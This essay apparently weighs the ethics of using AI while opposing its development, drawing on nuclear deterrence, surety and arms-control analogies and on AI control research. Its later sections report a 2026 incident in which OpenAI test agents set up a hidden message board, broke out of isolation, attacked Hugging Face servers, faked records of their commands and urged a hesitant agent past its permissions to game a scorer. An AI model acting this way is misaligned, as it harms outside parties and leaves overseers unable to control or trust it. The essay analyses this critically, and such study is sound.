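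Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought that deterrence counted as using nuclear weapons. He argued that American presidents had used them many times since 1945, in the way that someone uses a gun by pointing it at another person's head without firing. If he was right, a state that keeps a nuclear deterrent does more than hold its weapons. Asking a chatbot to summarise a report differs from this kind of use because it doesn't threaten anyone.

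Someone who uses AI while opposing its further development is probably most like a country such as Japan. Japan has no nuclear weapons and relies on American ones for protection, but every year it sponsors a UN resolution calling for the elimination of all nuclear weapons. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have criticised the Japanese government for not joining the treaty that bans them. Japan's position is consistent, because it can want protection until the weapons are gone. But its reliance gives the United States a reason to keep its weapons, and people who use AI may likewise give companies a reason to build more of it.

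### How use feeds development

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter didn't ask anyone to stop using systems already on the market. The distinction between using AI and developing it is clear in principle, but in practice use helps development in three ways.

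Anthropic told investors that it would reinvest its revenue in research, talent and computing infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026)). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's yearly revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that. Growing sales also attract investors. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026)), nearly five times its third-quarter revenue.

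Anthropic told investors that customers' feedback would help it improve its models. In 2025 it began training on individual users' conversations unless they opted out.

**Building successors.** AI companies use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones.

Civil nuclear power has a similar problem. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it runs, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Inspectors deal with this by keeping track of the used fuel. An AI user has no such assurance about where the money and data go, but can choose how much of either to supply:

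| Way of using AI | Pays the developer | Supplies training data | Helps build the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid chatbot | Yes | Often, unless the user opts out | Not directly |
| Free chatbot | No, though it adds to user numbers | Often, unless the user opts out | Not directly |
| Open-weight model on one's own computer | No | No | Not directly |
| A developer's own model, used by its engineers | No | Yes, if they keep the results | Yes |

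In *Using older AI models as a form of boycott*, a sympathiser of the campaign group PauseAI suggested using only older versions of ChatGPT to avoid creating demand for new ones. This would have little effect if the user had a subscription, since they would pay the same price whichever model they chose. An old open-weight model would serve the purpose better, though it would give worse answers and involve some technical trouble.

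### What a $20 subscription contributes

A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. In May 2026 Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $47 billion, which makes the subscriber's share about five parts in a billion. The company then took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, and at that pace the share is about three and a half parts in a billion.

Even a boycott by every individual customer might not slow Anthropic for long. About 85% of its revenue came from businesses, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* (2026). If that was still true in the third quarter, individuals paid about $2.5 billion. Revenue had grown by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter, so losing all individual customers would have erased roughly six weeks of growth. A business that spends $10 million a year brings in as much revenue as 40,000 subscribers, and Anthropic has about 250 customers of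 at least that size. An employee who persuades a large firm not to sign up could therefore achieve far more than one who cancels a personal account.

One argument for using AI while opposing its further development is that a single subscription is too small to matter morally. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made a similar argument about climate change in a 2005 article, *It's Not My Fault*. He considered a man who takes a car that uses a lot of petrol for a Sunday drive, just for fun, and could find no convincing principle that made the drive wrong, since it would not make climate change worse. He still thought that governments had to act and that citizens should press them to. On his view, the man can enjoy his drive while campaigning for a law against such drives. By the same reasoning, a campaigner can use a chatbot while asking for a ban on training better ones.

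Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore tiny effects. He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, but together they cause agony. Parfit thought that each torturer acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together do harm.

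The torturers in Parfit's example, though, do only harm, and they do it directly. An AI subscriber gets something useful, and the money leads to harm only if executives and investors later decide to spend it on something dangerous. The example shows that contributing a small share of a harm can be wrong, but not that it always is.

Another argument for taking small contributions seriously relies on probability. Suppose a company orders another $1 billion of computing equipment each time its yearly revenue rises by $1 billion. A $240 subscription has only about one chance in four million of triggering an order, but the order is so large that the subscription still adds $240 of equipment on average. Shelly Kagan made the same kind of argument about buying chicken in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011).

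Even a tiny share of an enormous possible harm may be significant. The careful newcomer in the previous section had a hypothetical 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and the risk rose in proportion to a year's revenue, then five parts in a billion of that risk would equal about 0.8 expected deaths.

The proportion is almost certainly wrong, because Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and won't delay a training run when a subscriber leaves. The true effect might be hundreds of times smaller than calculated. It might even be beneficial, if Anthropic is right that having a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer. But someone who gives Anthropic money for that reason has accepted its defence for building AI, and can't also say that using AI is unrelated to building it.

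Some people object to chatbots without claiming that their own use does any harm. The questioner in *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*, a LessWrong discussion, compared using them to eating at a restaurant run by people one despises. Most of us wouldn't eat there, even if our meal made no difference. Thomas Kwa answered that using chatbots was "a no-brainer", because they made him more productive and a boycott wasn't a realistic way to help the world. He thought the comparison failed because ChatGPT's makers had been reckless, not malicious. But many people would also avoid a restaurant whose owner was reckless with gas, so that distinction may not help much.

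### Developers who use their own models

The distinction between using AI and developing it holds for a customer planning a holiday, but hardly for an AI company's own engineers. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In its amended share filing, the company said Claude made over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, Financial Express reports.

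Those percentages make it hard to write a rule that bans development but allows use. The same model, on the same chips, might fix a billing system in the morning and improve a training method in the afternoon. A regulator would have to look inside the company to know which it was doing. The percentages don't measure how much of the progress is due to Claude, since a lot of code is routine and people may still decide what to build and whether it works.

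Anthropic's 14-day bar on new models doing research on their successors is an attempt, within one company, to separate using AI from using it to develop more advanced AI. A pause like the one proposed in 2023 wouldn't separate the two, because companies that stopped large training runs could still use their existing models to design the next generation. They might then make up much of the lost time when the pause ended.

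### What campaigners say and do

PauseAI wants governments to pause the development of superhuman AI. Its *Communication Strategy*, as of November 2025, told volunteers that they could use AI for research and for working on ideas, but shouldn't publish AI-generated content as their own. It was particularly firm about images and videos. The group's reason was that opponents could easily label volunteers as hypocrites, "even if we are not anti-AI".

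The charge would be weak, because PauseAI doesn't train models and asks only that others stop training dangerous ones. A pause would also disadvantage its own members, who would go without better chatbots. But the guidance deals with appearances more than effects. A volunteer who uses a $20-a-month AI subscription to research speeches gives an AI company as much money as one who uses it to make posters.

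The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Its preamble says innovative AI tools could bring great gains in health and prosperity. A doctor could therefore sign the statement and still use AI to read scans, or develop a better program for reading them. This position is easier to defend than opposing all new models, but harder to act on as a customer, because the companies that sell the leading chatbots are also trying to build superintelligence, and subscriptions help fund both.

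Others want people to refuse AI altogether. Some university teachers say that no ethical use is possible, because companies trained their models on work they had no permission to use and because AI harms the environment. Jim Lee, who runs DC Comics, promised in 2025 that the company would never support AI-generated stories or artwork. People like Lee avoid the charge of inconsistency, though many of them don't object to AI in other fields and aren't thinking about superintelligence.

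Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu argue against refusing to use AI in *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*, published in Undark. They compare urging people to abstain from AI to abstinence-only sex education, which research has found ineffective or worse. They expect billions of people to use AI whatever critics say, and worry that those who stay away will understand it less and be easier to deceive. They also argue that poorer communities would miss out on tools that privileged people already use to write essays and learn languages.

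This is a good argument against telling everyone to abstain. It is less persuasive against a person who abstains to avoid taking part in something wrong and doesn't expect abstaining to protect society. Critics can also learn a good deal about AI without paying for it.

Boycotting AI companies has a nuclear precedent. In 1986 the American group INFACT asked people to stop buying General Electric's light bulbs and appliances because the company also made parts for nuclear weapons. INFACT ended the boycott after General Electric sold its aerospace business in 1993. The end of the Cold War had made military work less attractive anyway, and another company took over the weapons work. An AI boycott could also just shift work to another company if customers switched to a competitor. It would probably do more good if the organizers demanded something specific, such as support for a verified pause,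 and ended the boycott when the company agreed.

### A supplier that refuses some uses

In 2026 the US government fell out with Anthropic over how it could use the company's AI, Claude. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

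Talks broke down in February. In early March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label previously used for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors may no longer use Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic and the Pentagon describe the company's refusals differently. In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). A company that refused all of those uses would have had little reason to sell to a military. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, and to support the war in Iran even after the talks had collapsed. Those uses are more consistent with Anthropic's shorter list of refusals than with Michael's.

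Selling a technology while forbidding certain uses of it isn't inconsistent. The United States has long sold uranium to other countries on condition that they don't make weapons from it. In this case, though, a company is selling to its own government.

### The charge of hypocrisy

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained that everyone who used to favour government control of AI now opposed it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has long called for more oversight of AI, took this as aimed at people like him. Wiblin (2026) replied that it matters how a government uses its control, as well as whether it has any. One can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when he closes them to collect bribes.

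His reply answers Andreessen's charge, because wanting safety rules for AI doesn't commit anyone to letting the army use it for everything. People often oppose three different things under the same name: building AI, using it for a particular purpose, and letting one institution control it. Anthropic objected only to two purposes. It continued building Claude and was willing to keep selling it to the Pentagon.

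Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, raised an objection that is harder to answer. He asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. Even a simple ban on targeting civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and he didn't want a supplier to have a say in that. Wiblin accepts that this could be a reasonable ground for ending the contract and finding another supplier, but he objects to punishing Anthropic. He also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' restrictions on military use as to want the military to decide for itself. But voters can favour restrictions without wanting Anthropic to interpret them, and Congress could write the restrictions into law.

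### Private terms for something like a bomb

Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, uses Anthropic's nuclear comparison to criticize the company. He works for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has invested in some of Anthropic's competitors. He imagines that in 1945 a private company called McBombalds, run by Robert Oppenheimer, has built the atomic bomb. President Truman wants to buy two. Oppenheimer will sell him only bombs that disarm themselves over cities, but keeps his own arsenal without that restriction.

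Few people would want Truman to accept. Torenberg thinks that if Amodei is right about AI, the American government now faces the same choice. Like Daalder, Torenberg thinks it is confused to go to war over an Iranian bomb while treating the next superweapon as ordinary private property. He argues that someone will have such power, so critics of the government must explain why anyone else deserves it more.

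The history of the bomb supports part of this. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project but had no say in where the bombs were dropped. Anthropic could answer that present-day Claude isn't a superweapon and that Amodei's warnings are mostly about later models. But that answer gets weaker as those models come closer to what he predicts.

Torenberg's argument supports public control of AI much better than it supports what the Pentagon did. The designation took Claude away from the department but left it fully in Anthropic's possession, which is the situation he considers intolerable. Wiblin points out that a government that really feared private superweapons would make rules for the whole industry and ask Congress for new laws. Public control also needn't mean letting the armed forces do whatever the law allows. In 1946, for example, Congress put the American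 nuclear programme under a civilian commission instead of the army.

Siegler would rather drop the nuclear comparison. He says people who insist on it should also want the government to take over AI development, which he thinks nobody serious proposes. Anthropic's opponents have no reason to drop it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that in November a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon in court by citing the company's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI.

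### Where the court cases stand

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. It has won one and lost the other. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)).

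On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law allowed the government to blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its restrictions, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

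On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but other parts of the federal government may still use it.

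The majority worried that Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse tasks that the department believed it had paid for. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the version already in use, and the judges relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its ability, in theory, to send updates. An army that has received a warhead doesn't have this worry about later versions, because warheads can't be trained to refuse orders.

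## Control of a bomb and control of an AI system

People who argue for keeping a dangerous technology while opposing a rival's usually assume that the owner controls what it does. A nuclear power can promise that its warheads will stay in their silos unless it is attacked. Other governments may doubt its sincerity, but they rarely doubt that it could keep the promise. AI companies can't yet promise that much control over their systems. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on another company, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

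### How a nuclear power controls its weapons

Americans call control over nuclear weapons "surety", which means keeping them safe, secure and under the positive control of those authorised to use them. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a Department of Defense handbook, states the aim, which insiders call the always/never rule. A weapon must always detonate on its target when the president orders it, and never at any other time.

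Surety includes rules for the people who work with the weapons. The armed forces guard the weapons, screen everyone who works near them and rescreen those people periodically. At least two trained people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Only the president can order a launch. Missile and submarine crews need a code from outside before they can carry out the order.

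The rest depends on the weapon's design. Some weapons have permissive action links, the coded locks that Matheny wanted to imitate for AI, and some destroy their own critical parts if anyone tampers with them. Inside a modern American warhead, a barrier keeps electricity away from the parts that set it off, and two independent switches, called stronglinks, must turn on before current can pass. One turns on only for a signal showing that a person intends to use the weapon. Designers are not allowed to store that signal in the weapon, so someone has to enter it. The other turns on when sensors detect the motion of a real flight to a target. If a fire or crash threatens the stronglinks, a component called the weaklink should fail first and disable the weapon.

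The department requires the chance of a premature nuclear explosion to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. These are design requirements, and nobody can verify them by direct testing because it would take too many trials.

"Always" and "never" conflict because every lock is one more thing that might fail during a war. The US military also quantifies "always". Under an instruction discussed in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), the services estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the Air Force cared so much about "always" that it kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, but the Air Force denies this.

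### Accidents and false alarms

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. In *The final switch*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) explains how one of them went through nearly every step of a real attack. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that the crew would have removed on a mission. The bomb's power came on, its parachute opened, and it sent the signal to fire when it hit the ground. One switch, still set to "safe", prevented the explosion.

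Parker Jones of Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, analysed the accident and counted four safety devices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). One didn't work in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more. The fourth was the simple low-voltage switch. Wellerstein cites a Sandia film in which engineers mention some 30 incidents of that kind of switch moving by accident. On the second bomb, the impact turned the switch to "armed" but also damaged its contacts, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

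Sandia's experts knew they couldn't make the weapons perfectly safe. Carl Carlson, the physicist who apparently wrote a 1959 study of the problem, thought keeping weapons ready for war meant accepting some chance of an accident. He also warned that someone might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war. In the mid-1970s his successors found that they couldn't even calculate how unsafe a weapon was in some kinds of accident.

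Warning systems can fail as well. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently caused the warnings. The Soviet government had full control of its warheads that night, but it could have fired them in response to a false alarm.

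The political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly secret archives for such close calls and described them in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He used them to compare two theories, which Purcell, in a review also titled *The Limits of Safety*, calls high-reliability theory and normal accident theory. Supporters of the first believe that good organisations can run dangerous technology safely through training and backups. Supporters of the second believe that serious accidents will eventually happen in complicated, closely connected systems.

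Sagan's evidence mostly favoured the pessimists. In *Limits of safety*, a conference paper on the same research, he gives three reasons why nuclear organisations can't be completely safe. Backups often share a hidden weakness with the systems they back up. A failure in one part quickly spreads to others. And people in the organisation have their own interests, which limit what the organisation learns from accidents.

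A crash in 1968 illustrates the first reason. A B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs came down on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, where it had been watching an American early-warning radar so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack on the radar from a broken communications link. If it had hit the radar station instead, commanders would have lost contact with both the station and the aircraft that was supposed to tell them why the station had gone silent.

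Nuclear powers therefore control their weapons less well than they would like. But at Goldsboro and Thule, and in Petrov's bunker, the danger came from damaged equipment, false information or human error. A warhead can't copy itself or pursue a goal, so it won't try to get around a switch that prevents it from exploding. Engineers can list the things that might set it off, such as fire, lightning or a fall, and protect it against each. An AI agent is harder to control because it may search for gaps in the safeguards they build.

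### A launch order and a decision to release a model

In her War on the Rocks article on the Manhattan Project mindset, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is useful for showing how much can depend on one person. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have proposed limiting it, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to a launch. People in the AI industry have similar worries. One of Sam Altman's former colleagues told another that Altman shouldn't be the one with his finger on the button, and in June 2026 Dario Amodei called for the government to be able to stop the release of risky models.

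The two cases differ in what happens if the person in control is unfit. Congress can impeach a president, the vice president and cabinet can remove a president's powers under the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of war. Gibbons sees few consequences for AI executives who abandon their public promises, and she wants regulation that covers every company.

Her second comparison concerns surety, which is hard to maintain in a business that depends on wide distribution. She credits the companies with some modest precautions, but argues that if AI is as dangerous as some experts say, they should protect it as carefully as states protect nuclear weapons. She is not sure they can, since the models are already widespread and still improving.

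Gibbons is right that guardrails are missing, but most of them would apply to the decision to release a model. Congress could require a second signature for that decision, as some countries do for a nuclear launch. This would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible, and no one had ordered an attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

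Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It started tens of thousands of AI agents and intended each to work alone, without access to the internet.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had set up and used a message board that OpenAI didn't know about, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

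According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran their own commands on dozens of its servers, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

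The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Many of them had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. They had found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' written reasoning, conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI also names looking up solutions as a main cause. These accounts are compatible, because Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the investigation that some agents did want solutions to particular tasks, though this was not the most common reason. OpenAI's scorer never checked how the agents got their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

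Many of the agents' tasks were impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to make failure look like success. Gibbons mistakenly writes that their task turned out to be possible.

The agents showed little sign of wanting to harm anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt found that agents often tried to tamper with the records of their work but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because some of them recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a deadline of six minutes. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, points out that at least one agent refused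 to take part because it considered the attack malicious. So the models could recognise the problem and decline, but hundreds of agents took part.

The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI decided which questions they could examine and could remove confidential details, though they say they disclosed any important removal. The same commenter wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash.

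### How much the test explains

OpenAI had set up the test badly. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The company had also reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and the agents shared an internal service that didn't keep its users apart. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. METR and Redwood did not check this, because OpenAI had excluded safeguards from their investigation.

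These mistakes help to explain why so many agents looked for a way to cheat and how they got out, but much less why agents carried on when they knew the attack was outside their task. OpenAI thinks training was partly responsible. A training run that contributed to the main model rewarded attempts to get round the limits, and these attempts became more common during the run. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI concluded that its alignment work, which is meant to make models follow their operators' wishes, had failed as much as its security had.

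OpenAI also had warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or failed to act on. Agents first used an improvised message board in May, during training, and one of the company's teams noticed something of the kind late that month. But the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. They repaired the affected service and let testing resume. These failures resemble Sagan's third problem, though the published account suggests that information failed to reach the right people, not that anyone hid it to protect themselves. OpenAI was more open afterwards than the American government had been about Goldsboro, when the public waited decades for the details.

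The attack is harder to dismiss as one company's mistake because Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer after its own agents exceeded their limits. Simulations have produced more alarming results, but they deserve less weight because models may behave differently in a war game than they would with real weapons. In a King's College London study, AI models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated international crises, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite another study in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot because it involved real servers.

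### The two-state example with a risk of losing control

In the earlier example, the opportunist scored 4 for building alone, 3 if both states refrained, 1 if both built and 0 if only its rival built. It scored higher by building, whether or not its rival built. Suppose each state that builds AI has a chance *q* of losing control of it, independently of the other. If either loses control, everyone scores −100 instead of the scores above.

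If the rival refrains, refraining is still worth 3. Building is worth 4 with probability 1 − *q* and −100 with probability *q*, an average of 4 − 104*q*. Building is therefore better than refraining only if *q* is below 1/104.

If the rival builds, the opportunist faces the rival's risk even if it refrains, so refraining is worth −100*q*. If the opportunist also builds, it scores 1 when both states keep control, which has probability (1 − *q*)², and −100 otherwise. Building is therefore worth (1 − *q*)² − 100[1 − (1 − *q*)²], or 101(1 − *q*)² − 100. This is better than −100*q* only if 101(1 − *q*) exceeds 100, which means *q* must be below 1/101.

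Both limits are slightly below 1%. The table shows what happens when the risk is 5%.

| The opportunist's choice | If the rival refrains | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain, with no risk of losing control | 3 | 0 |
| Build, with no risk of losing control | 4 | 1 |
| Refrain, with a 5% risk for each builder | 3 | −5 |
| Build, with a 5% risk for each builder | −1.2 | −8.85 |

Refraining is now better for the opportunist whether or not the rival builds, so the rival's programme no longer gives it a reason to build. A second AI project would add a new danger without reducing the danger from the first. But the opportunist has more reason than before to oppose the rival's project. If the opportunist refrains, the rival's decision to build lowers the opportunist's payoff by 8 points, compared with 3 when control was certain. A state that accepted these numbers would oppose every AI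 project, including its own.

The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how bad a loss of control is. If it scored −10 instead of −100, building would still be better at a risk of 5%. The score for losing the race matters just as much. Suppose a government thinks living under its rival's AI would be half as bad as a loss of control, and scores it at −50 instead of 0. Once its rival builds, that government does better by building too unless *q* is more than about 50%. This is probably closer to how Amodei sees a Chinese lead. But the government should still refrain if its rival does, because the limit in that case is still 1/104, so it should want a verified halt for both sides.

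The two risks may not be independent either. If both countries use similar methods, their AI systems may escape control for the same reasons. When the rival builds, building is worthwhile for the opportunist only if the chance that its own AI escapes and the rival's does not is below 1/101. If the two systems always fail together, that chance is zero, and the opportunist may as well build. If each system has a 5% risk of escaping, the rival's would have to escape in more than about four-fifths of the cases in which the opportunist's did for building to be worthwhile. If the rival refrains, there is no second system to fail, so building is still a bad bet.

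A state can't justify building just by being more careful than its rival. Even if the rival builds, the state's own risk must be below 1/101, however high the rival's risk is. The exception is a state whose project makes its rival safer, as Anthropic claims to do with its competitors. To justify building with a 2% risk of its own, a state would have to reduce its rival's risk from 5% to about 4%.

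Real governments would also disagree about *q*. A state that put its own risk at 0.1% would build even if everybody else put it at 5%, and the most confident state would probably go first. The example removes one reason for building AI, but states would still need a treaty.

### Whether people can keep control

The risk in the example is fixed, but research could lower the actual risk. After Goldsboro and later accidents, American engineers developed new safety standards and better switches, though this took many years. OpenAI has said it will isolate its agents better, restrict their internet access and use much more computing power to monitor their reasoning. Researchers have also looked for ways to use an AI safely even if it is trying to do harm. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had a weaker but trusted model check code written by a stronger one and send the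 most suspicious parts to people.

Such monitoring depends on accurate records. During the July incident, agents worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the records they examined, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. There is also no agreed way to show that a model is safe. Fujimoto and Benz describe how American inspectors measured the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz don't think researchers can yet examine the inside of an AI model and reach a conclusion that other experts would all accept.

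Someone who expects research to succeed has a reason to wait for it. If better methods could bring the risk from 5% to below 1%, the opportunist should wait until they do. Anthropic would answer that some of that research needs more capable models. If so, waiting would reduce the risk by less.

Others point out that AI has only as much autonomy as people give it. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. An enemy could manipulate the information the machine received, and there is no record of past nuclear wars to train it on. American law also calls for keeping a human involved. Above all, political leaders don't want to give up the most important decision they could make. Nuclear forces have used automation for decades without handing over that decision.

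The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) is less confident. Governments increasingly agree that a human must decide, but they haven't agreed on what this means or how to enforce it. A president with a few minutes to respond might simply accept whatever a computer recommended. Nuclear weapons are also becoming more digital. The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* announced new rules to deal with this, and an official said the old ones had hardly changed since 1960.

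The argument about permission is stronger for missile launches than for ordinary AI agents. A company can give an agent fewer tools or have a person approve each important step, and a chatbot that answers one question is much less autonomous than an agent that works alone for days. But the agents in July used the internet and talked to one another, though OpenAI had allowed neither. AI companies also have their own version of the always/never problem. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when a task is hard, and everyone wants it to stop at its limits. OpenAI lists its agents' persistence among the main causes of the attack.

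Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to remain a tool that people can control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on access, can keep even very capable AI in check. They also doubt that anyone would give great power to a system that had not first proved reliable in less important work.

The July attack offers them some support. OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, and the damage was limited, so this was at most a temporary loss of control. But their forecast depends on companies holding back systems that have already misbehaved. OpenAI resumed its tests about six weeks after one of its teams had seen agents getting around their limits.
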